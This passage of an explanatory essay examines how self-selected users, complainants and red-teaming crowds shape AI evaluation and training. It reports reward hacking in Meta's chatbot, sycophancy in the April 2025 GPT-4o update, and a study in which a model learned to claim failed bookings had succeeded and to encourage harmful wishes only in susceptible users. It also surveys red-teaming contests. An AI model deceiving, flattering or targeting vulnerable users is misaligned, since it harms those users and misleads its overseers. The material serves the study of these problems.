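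OpenAI did find smaller faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer. Codex also became less accurate when it had to summarize a long conversation several times to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions included these summaries. Users were connecting Codex to more outside tools, though it did better in OpenAI's tests with simpler setups. Some of the decline may therefore have come from how people used Codex.

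Complaints about speed were partly right as well. Users said tasks took much longer, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall. When engineers read some of the reported sessions, they found Codex retrying tasks and waiting longer each time. A user waiting for a finished task would notice the delay, even if each response came quickly.

OpenAI's investigation may also have missed a fault that the user johnzfitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The fault first shipped on October 1, 2025, so it was present throughout the investigation. In January 2026, johnzfitch sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect, and a fix followed. This alone doesn't show that the original complaints were right, because a fault can be real without affecting many people.

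In August 2024, Anthropic also responded to complaints that Claude had become less helpful. It said that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it hadn't changed the model or the system that ran it (quoted in Willison, 2024). If Anthropic was right, this is a clearer example of a false alarm. But staff failed to reproduce the later faults at first, so an initial investigation that finds nothing isn't strong evidence that nothing is wrong.

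### Do partisans make good fault-finders?

Committed critics have more reason than satisfied users to test a model at length, save the results and complain again if the company dismisses their first complaint. No study seems to have tested whether critics find more faults than other people do, but the Claude and Codex cases give the idea some support. In both, persistent users provided details that helped the companies find real faults.

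However, these were mostly heavy users of tools they relied on, and nothing in the accounts shows that they disliked AI. Some were angry with the company, and Fortune (2026) reports that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. The cases therefore show the value of users who know a product well and care about it, and such users aren't necessarily skeptics.

The companies' accounts describe the faults that engineers confirmed, but not how many complaints they checked or what share were wrong. The Birdwatch study found that professional fact-checkers usually agreed with partisan volunteers about misleading tweets. Those volunteers could see the whole tweet, though, whereas a user who blames Claude's mistakes on a shortage of computing power can't see Anthropic's servers.

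Checking reports also takes time. During its investigation, OpenAI's team sorted through more than 100 issues a day. If each took 15 minutes, that would be 25 hours of work, enough for about three full-time engineers. If one report in 200 revealed a new fault, each new fault would take 50 hours to find. That would be worthwhile for a bug that leaks passwords, but not for a minor punctuation error. If a campaign produced 1,000 hostile reports a day, a team that can check 100 a day might not reach an important one for over a week, even if every report were sincere.

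The best way to sort complaints and bug reports is by what they contain. If a report includes the prompt, the answer and the product version, an engineer can check the claim, whoever sent it. Anthropic credited its 2026 fixes to people who had used its feedback command or posted specific examples that staff could reproduce. OpenAI improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it.

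Even when individual reports are good, the number of complaints can mislead. In 2025, Anthropic started investigating when complaints became more frequent and persistent, but publicity or a protest can produce the same pattern. Still, ignoring surges would have delayed the discovery of real bugs. An easier first step is to check a random sample of the new complaints to see whether they began before or after a change to the product. But when complaints about Claude jumped on August 29, 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to the server change it had made that day.

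### Official channels for public reports

Governments have begun to ask for reports about AI too. In December 2025, a memo from the White House budget office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told federal agencies how to buy language models free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas", the aim of an executive order President Trump had signed in July. The memo's requirements include a way for users to give feedback, according to a short summary of the same title by GovWhitePapers. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own products, which would make user complaints a more important outside check.

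Reports of political bias are especially likely to depend on who sends them. In experiments by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant than Democrats did in the same answers. The number of complaints an agency receives could therefore change when its staff change after an election, even if the model stays the same. To check a complaint, the agency could ask the model the same question with the parties or positions swapped and compare the two answers. It could also record how many employees use each model, so that a popular model doesn't look worse just because it has more users.

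California's AI safety law, SB 53, lets members of the public report a narrower class of problem, critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Officials then need to establish whether one serious event happened, so the person's dislike of the company should do less harm there than in a tally of biased answers.

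## What happens when a model is trained on its users' ratings?

Training on user ratings makes a model better at winning approval, whether or not its answers deserve it. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 is one example. Training can also change who uses the model, and therefore who rates the next version. There is evidence for the separate steps of this feedback loop, but no public study seems to have followed real users through several rounds.

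### The feedback loop

A developer uses chatbot answers and users' ratings of them to build a reward signal, often with a model that predicts ratings, like the one Meta trained on hearts. The chatbot then answers sample questions, the predictor scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After the developer releases the changed chatbot, some people who dislike the change leave, and the next ratings come from those who stay.

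In a made-up example, a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 400 like flattery and 600 dislike it. In each round, 10% of those who like flattery and 5% of the others give a rating, and everyone's rating favours the style they prefer. The developer then trains the model so that its share of flattering answers matches the share of ratings that favoured flattery. Users who like flattery never leave. The share of the others who leave is half the share of answers that are flattering, so if 60% of answers are flattering, 30% of those users leave.

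| Round | Users who like flattery | Users who dislike it | Ratings that favour flattery | Flattering answers after training | Users who then leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 40 of 70 | 57% | 171 |
| 2 | 400 | 429 | 40 of 61 | 65% | 140 |
| 3 | 400 | 289 | 40 of 54 | 73% | 106 |

Only 40% of the original users liked flattery, but by the third round 73% of answers contained it. The share of answers that suited the user who received them rose from 49% to 54%. A developer who watched only that figure would think the model was improving, even though nearly a third of the users had left before the third round.

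If both groups rated equally often, flattery would still grow from 40% to 52% of answers, because users who have left no longer give ratings. In practice, new users arrive and developers don't train on ratings alone, so flattery should usually grow more slowly.

The illustration assumes that unhappy users leave, and Meta's data gives this some support. Han and colleagues found that new users whose first-day thumbs-down rate was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. Users with a higher rate of hearts or thumbs-up had better odds of staying. These are only correlations, and someone who arrived determined to dislike the product might click thumbs-down and leave regardless of how it responded.

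### How training for hearts changed Meta's chatbot

Meta also tested giving more weight to predicted hearts in training. It kept the weight for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, varied the weight for hearts, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

| Weight for hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
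| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often pressed a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model learned this pattern, and the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

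Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They were already common in emotional conversations, so people who use a chatbot for company strongly influenced the reward. The predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the model for rightly refusing a request.

The 28% increase was a rise from 1 heart per 1,000 messages to only about 1.3. The experiment shows that the more cheerful model pleased people who press hearts, but not whether everyone else preferred it.

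### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. To update GPT-4o, OpenAI first trained a model to imitate good answers, then used several reward signals to score new answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The balance between these reward signals affects how the model behaves.

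The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also contributed to the sycophancy.

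*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes how engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and put the best few through A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

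OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, though according to OpenAI, their hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

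The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. On Sunday night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

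The version OpenAI restored was also too flattering. Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic, but the company had reversed only the latest one. Returning to an older version would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers' judgment. In its initial report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, let users choose among several personalities, and look for more democratic ways to gather feedback on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

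Even a perfectly representative set of thumbs ratings might have produced a model much like HH, because part of the trouble was that people enjoy flattery in the moment. OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback", not a faction of enthusiasts, and neither report describes who gave the ratings. HH also did well on daily return visits, which the company can count without anyone choosing to leave a rating. The users who complained in public were self-selected, but they helped expose in a weekend what the A/B tests had missed.

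It's also unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without it. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained heavily on such signals had improved little in OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning.

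OpenAI didn't give up on this kind of training. In a later memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to the Journal's reporting cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. This could mean the long-term measures OpenAI had promised or more of the short-term ones.

### Can a model learn to exploit a few users?

HH flattered users in general. A model that can tell users apart could behave badly only toward those who reward it for doing so, which would be harder to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

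The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. After each batch of conversations, training made answers like the best-rated ones more likely and answers like the worst-rated ones less likely. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure themselves and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme.

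At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way. The researchers then changed a therapy scenario so that only 2% of users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful wishes, such as wanting to use drugs. These users' background notes included hints that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful wishes in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate answers. It still learned to do this when the notes didn't describe the 2% as gullible.

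A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 40% of susceptible users, while harmful encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users.

| How the model behaves | Overall thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 69.4% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
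| Harmful encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 70.4% |

A model that had to treat all users alike would score much higher by giving sound advice. But if it can recognize the susceptible users, encouraging them raises its score slightly without lowering the ratings it gets from everyone else. The developer would see approval rise by one percentage point, but not the cause.

Williams and colleagues had trouble preventing this. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Ordinary tests for sycophancy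 and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem, and the model scored the same on them as before training when only 2% of users were susceptible.

The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers and used their ratings as the only reward, whereas companies normally combine user feedback with other rewards. Similar behaviour emerged in larger models, but again with simulated users.

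Later work supports parts of the result. Meta's experiment confirmed that models learn to game real users' reactions, but Han and colleagues didn't check whether the model treated susceptible people differently. None of the later studies in this section shows a deployed model singling out such people.

Other research suggests that sycophancy has additional causes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it at successive stages in the training of SmolLM3, a small open model. One test used Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The model validated the poster in 5% of cases before it was trained to imitate sample answers and in 62% afterwards. This increase came before any training on preferences. Human approval could still have contributed indirectly, since the sample answers may have come from models trained to please people. Even so, a developer couldn't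 assume that removing thumbs data from training would eliminate sycophancy.

### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Anthropic has studied how real users rate conversations in which Claude might mislead them or make their decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues call this *disempowerment* and distinguish three kinds: a user may come to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that isn't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a far-fetched conspiracy theory, declare that a user's partner is "toxic", or write a message to an ex that the user sends word for word.

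The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. They then compared users' ratings in the more than 500,000 rated conversations they had already searched for a trend over time.

| Kind of disempowerment | Severe risk in ordinary conversations | Ratings when there was a moderate or severe risk | Ratings when the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
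| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Borrowed value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against one's values | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Well below average |

People who had sent a message Claude wrote sometimes returned to say that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. A thumbs-up given before they sent it would have recorded only their satisfaction with the draft. The low ratings in the last column are partly a result of how the researchers selected cases, because they found many of them by looking for expressions of regret.

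False beliefs are more worrying for anyone who relies on ratings. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still rated the conversation favourably. They apparently didn't know anything was wrong, so waiting longer before asking for a rating might not help.

The higher ratings don't prove that people prefer risky answers. Anthropic warns that the people who rated these conversations may not be typical of Claude's users. People who confide in Claude may also be fonder of it and rate all its answers generously. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to show similar users different answers to the same message, which this study couldn't do.

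It did test what training might do with such preferences. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and picked the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way didn't substantially change the rate of disempowering ones. A broader reward therefore seems safer than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

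Heavy users may supply a disproportionate share of ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots more. Either way, training on the heaviest users' ratings would give extra influence to a group that is doing worse than average.

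### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking more, but many people found it cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

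OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing the change on January 29 (OpenAI, 2026). Business and education customers could still use the model in custom chatbots until April 3. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could have been about 800,000 people, or fewer if OpenAI meant daily users. The share was higher among people who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in 20 paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

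Far fewer people campaigned in public. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, posted on X between August 2025 and March 2026 by 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. Wu used a language model to sort the posts by what users asked for and why.

| What posts with a clear demand asked for | Share of those posts |
|---|---|
| More explanation and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
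| Continued or restored access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to changes that altered the model's behaviour | 21% |
| More control over which model they used | 20% |
| An end to ridicule of GPT-4o's users | 13% |
| Fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

These figures are approximate, because Wu hasn't yet checked the sorting of demands against human judgment. They also count posts, not people, so the accounts that post most affect them most.

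The complaint about altered behaviour had a factual basis. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. This also makes the ratings harder to use, because someone who clicked thumbs-down on "GPT-4o" might have been rating a different model.

Among posts that gave a reason for wanting to keep GPT-4o, the most common was trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship (37%), followed by the style and quality of its answers (31%) and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports a similar mixture. Of its 1,482 posts, 402 expressed an emotional attachment, while others came from people who had built their work around the way the model behaved and now had to start again. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle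 East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reports that some users called GPT-4o an accessibility aid for people with disabilities or chronic illness.

A loud minority may have swayed OpenAI's decisions. The company reversed the removal in a day, and later said that feedback from "a subset" of paying users had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which far more people use. Users' attachment to the model may also have come from its training. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost abilities, and cites a researcher's warning that a model designed for emotional attunement can lead people to resist its removal. If so, training on approval had helped create a group of users who would defend the resulting model. The grief posts on Reddit fit this account.

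OpenAI may instead have been listening to the people with the most at stake. Users who had never chosen GPT-4o lost nothing when it disappeared, so the company would have learned little about the harm from a poll of all users. The campaigners knew the old model well, and many gave practical reasons for keeping it. In the end, OpenAI still retired it in February, although posting peaked around then.

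OpenAI was also under pressure from sources other than the campaign. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI might have made its later models warmer even without the hashtag campaign.

Both readings are partly right, because OpenAI made two kinds of decision. The first was to restore GPT-4o as an option and give its users time to move. Those users were the right people to ask about this, however few they were, though their wish to keep the model didn't show whether it was safe for them. The second was to make newer models warmer, which affected everyone else too. OpenAI's retirement announcement gives no figures showing whether other users also wanted this or only the campaigners did.

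## Who joins red-teaming crowds, and what do they miss?

A developer can invite a red-teaming crowd to look for harmful or faulty behaviour instead of waiting for complaints. Those who join tend to have the time, skill or motive to spend hours on the task, and a few of them can do most of the testing. Pay, prizes and instructions steer them toward some harms and away from others. No study appears to have measured whether these testers like AI, so the idea that enthusiasts dominate is an inference from how organizers recruit them.

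### Who takes part

In an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 Americans, nearly all recruited through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. About 50 of them made about 80% of the 38,961 attempts, or roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else.

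Only 115 of the workers answered a demographic survey. None of the respondents was under 25, two were 65 or older, and one was Hispanic. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the busiest workers differed from the rest.

Ganguli and colleagues found that the busiest workers had not distorted their comparison of different models. But no statistical adjustment can account for harms that the crowd never looked for. For example, the models could write some Python, but the researchers saw no attempts to misuse this ability. Anthropic's staff also found kinds of failure that were missing from the crowd's data.

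Later exercises were open to the public. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tested models from several leading companies. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives the organizers' figures. In autumn 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supported an online exercise open to any adult living in the country. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The largest recent contests took place on Gray Swan Arena, a website where people compete to break AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one from spring 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a later one.

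| Exercise | People | Conversations or attempts | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid crowd | 324 | 38,961 | 120 |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Over 2,200 | 17,469 | 8 |
| NIST online exercise, 2024 | 457 | Not given | – |
| Gray Swan Arena, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 900 |
| Gray Swan Arena, later contest | 464 | 271,588 | 585 |

Individuals probably varied widely around these averages. If effort in the 2025 contest was as concentrated as in Anthropic's crowd, about 300 people made 1.4 million of the attempts. A large number of attempts can therefore reflect the interests of a fairly small group.

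Professional red-teamers also have similar backgrounds. All 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had trained in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The interviewees were self-selected too, since only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that most company employees who test models know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics.

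### How rewards choose the testers and the harms

Paying for each task attracts people who want the money, whether or not they care about AI, and encourages them to work fast. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Some of them reused a single request for an insult, changing only the target and the first letter, so their many attempts explored very little.

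Red-teaming events held at conferences attract people who are willing to travel to them. Michigan Public (2023) describes a student who went to DEF CON specifically for the AI challenge. The organizers widened the group somewhat by including 220 community college students. But *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that the prize was a high-end Nvidia graphics card, which would appeal more to someone who runs AI models at home than to a nurse or a teacher. It also reports that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, which is too little time to discover that a chatbot makes people depend on it over several months.

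Scoring rules influence which failures contestants look for as much as the prize does. The 2025 Gray Swan contest divided $171,800 among contestants based on the number of successful breaks, speed and being first. An automated judge made the initial decisions, and experts reviewed appeals. Contestants therefore had good reason to pursue failures that they could produce quickly and a judge could easily recognize. They had little reason to test whether a model treats job applicants unfairly, which might take thousands of comparisons to show.

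Organizers can change what participants look for. At DEF CON in 2024, they asked for flaws missing from the model's documentation rather than one-off failures, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*.

Some organizers appeal to people's wish to make AI safer, which could attract people who worry about AI as well as fans of it. Even the paid workers in Anthropic's crowd said they enjoyed the task and felt they were helping to make AI less harmful.

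Selection can also build up from one exercise to the next. After NIST's online exercise, organizers chose the team for an in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. These were presumably capable testers, but they had scored by making three applications reveal TV spoilers, give harmful food advice or invent travel information, so people who were good at noticing other harms were less likely to be invited.

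Instructions narrow the search further. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted instructions from five real exercises to name different harms and gave them to an AI attacker. Over about 20,800 attempts, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). Human red-teamers might respond differently, since they can ignore instructions or get bored.

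### What crowds look for and what users flag

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about people. It describes a Google DeepMind method that gives each tester a specific assignment, such as a rule to make the model break and a demographic group to target. The researchers compared its testers' conversations with those from Anthropic's crowd, those from DEF CON, and those that ordinary chatbot users had flagged as bad. They used software to sort samples from all four sets into 20 topics.

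| Topic | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% | 13% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | Under 1% | 12% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |

Advice, software and images made up 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1% of the red-team conversations. Some of this gap is deliberate, because organizers asked testers to look for serious harms. STAR's testers also couldn't upload files, which some chatbots allow. People who flag conversations are self-selected too, so the last column doesn't show how common each problem is.

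The differences between the three crowds are harder to dismiss. Anthropic let its workers choose their topics, and they concentrated on malicious requests. A developer who wants to cover a wide range of harms probably has to assign topics, as STAR did, and accept that testers will miss anything not on the list.

### Who decides what is unsafe?

After someone finds a suspicious answer, somebody has to decide whether it's harmful. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The crowd's majority verdict differed from a safety expert's in 34% of cases. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. The experts came from the team that wrote the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd knew less well.

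Crowd members also disagreed with one another. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user got back. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 16 of 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 9 of 25 White raters.

That difference can lead small panels to opposite verdicts, and most safety datasets use only three to five raters per conversation. If a developer picked three of those White raters at random and took the majority vote, the panel would call the conversation unsafe 29% of the time. A panel of three of the Black raters, picked the same way, would call it unsafe 79% of the time.

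Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap may be smaller. Across the wider set of 1,340 conversations, they found that race, gender and age affected judgements in combination, and that the severity of the content also affected them.

Weidinger and colleagues tested whether raters judge a conversation differently when it targets a group they belong to. These matched raters said the chatbot had broken the rules on hate speech or stereotypes in 45% of cases. For unmatched raters, the paper reports 30% in one place and 39% in another. The higher figure is more plausible, because unmatched raters' separate rates for hate speech and stereotypes were both 41%. The difference between the two groups was clear only for hate speech (50% versus 41%), since the gap for stereotypes (44% versus 41%) was small enough that it could be due to chance.

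Matched raters more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. Unmatched raters seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass, and more willing to accept an answer because it included a disclaimer. Matching the testers who wrote the attacks did not significantly change how often the attacks succeeded. These results suggest that a developer who can match only one group should match the raters.

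Higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because there is no independent standard for offensiveness. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the most relevant experience and deserve priority. That rule is reasonable for hate speech but would be harder to apply to political bias, where each party may see itself as the target.

### Are the testers enthusiasts?

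DICES and STAR sorted people by demographics, not by their opinion of AI. In other experiments, attitudes to AI had mostly modest effects on ratings of quality, but those results may not carry over to judgements of safety.

NIST (2025) came closest to asking about attitudes in a red-teaming exercise when it asked testers whether they would use the application again. They answered after trying to break it, so a "no" could reflect what they had just seen rather than a settled attitude. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) surveyed 41 people about AI before a university hacking contest, but they were using AI to solve puzzles, not testing it for faults.

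Red-teaming crowds probably overrepresent people who find AI interesting, whether they favor it or distrust it. The case that these crowds tilt toward enthusiasts rests on the presence of computer scientists, people who travel to a hacker convention, and contestants who make hundreds of attempts. But many people enjoy breaking things they distrust, and in Quinnipiac's poll, half of the Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it. Organizers could learn more about testers' views by asking a few questions about AI at sign-up, before testers see the model.

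Attitudes could still affect which faults a crowd finds. Suppose a developer wants people to test an AI that writes up notes from medical appointments.

An enthusiast testing an AI that writes notes on medical appointments might try to make it reveal another patient's notes, or give it a two-hour appointment to see whether it loses track. A skeptic might check whether it invents symptoms, what the company does with the recordings, and whether a patient can refuse to be recorded. A patient with a strong accent might find that it wrote down the wrong drug. That patient is an affected outsider, who never chose the product and may not know that AI wrote the notes.

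These are guesses, but they fit the Reddit posts in which heavy users described failures during long tasks and a patient objected to an AI note-taker. A crowd of only enthusiasts could report hundreds of real failures without noticing that the product works less well for people with certain accents. Adding skeptics might not solve this, because they could have the same accents as the enthusiasts. The developer would need to recruit patients, and probably pay them and help them record what went wrong.

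### Why failures found are not a failure rate

In the later Gray Swan contest, participants held 271,588 chats, made 67,634 submissions and succeeded 8,648 times. That is a success rate of 3.2% per chat, or 12.8% per submission. Neither figure measures how often the models fail in ordinary use, because everyone in the contest was trying to make them fail.

Persistence also raises the number of successes. If a request has probability *p* of producing a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* tries is

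1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider a request that works 1% of the time. After 392 tries, the chance of at least one success is 98%. They chose 392 because a published comparison had given one attack method that many tries per request and a rival method only one. The reported success rates, 89% and 31%, are therefore weak evidence of which method was better.

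Practice can have a similar effect. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, after contestants had spent weeks learning what worked on other models. The organizers warned that this might have inflated o3's failure rate.

To estimate failures in ordinary use, a developer also needs to know how often people make each kind of request. Here is a made-up example:

| Kind of request | Requests per million | Chance of a bad answer | Bad answers per million requests |
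|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get dangerous help | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Requests for everyday advice | 300,000 | 2% | 6,000 |

A red-teaming crowd might estimate the 20% reasonably well, but it wouldn't show how rare such requests are. If nobody tested everyday advice, the crowd would also miss all 6,000 bad answers.

Checking a random sample of ordinary conversations would avoid that problem, but errors by the judge would then matter more. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and an automated judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would report a failure rate of about 5.1%, roughly 50 times the true rate, so people would need to check a sample of its decisions.

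NIST had one group red-team each application by trying to break it, while another group used it for normal tasks. Of the three applications in its published examples, two received worse risk scores in red-teaming. The third, which answered questions about TV shows, had a worse risk score in ordinary use (4.29 out of 10) than in red-teaming (3.55).

Experts who read the transcripts scored the TV application about the same in both settings. The difference came from the users, who reported no spoilers but gave its answers only middling marks for helpfulness and completeness. NIST didn't ask the red team about either quality. On the experts' measure of broken rules, the application did worse with the red team (5.40 compared with 3.26), which had been trying to make it reveal spoilers. The pilot was small, with 508 annotated conversations across all the applications, but it shows that the two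 kinds of test can pick up different problems.

### Isn't red-teaming meant to find the worst cases?

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that none of this matters much, because red-teaming is meant to find the worst things a model can do, not to measure ordinary use. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use and call it an "existence proof". One confirmed case of an AI agent leaking medical records shows that the fault exists, whoever found it and however many attempts it took.

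The reply is most convincing for security, where the bias in who joins could even be useful. Like contestants, criminals choose to take part, practise for weeks and share what works, so a crowd of skilled, persistent contestants may resemble them more than a representative sample of the public would.

The evidence is weaker when a crowd finds nothing. Anthropic's crowd recorded no misuse of the models' coding ability because nobody tried it, and failures there could have been among the worst. A search for worst cases also depends on who decides what is bad, as the disagreement over the lynching remark shows. Some serious harms involve no attacker, such as a wrong drug in a patient's notes. A developer needs to know who took part and what they tried before treating a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

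## How large can the error be, and can weighting correct it?

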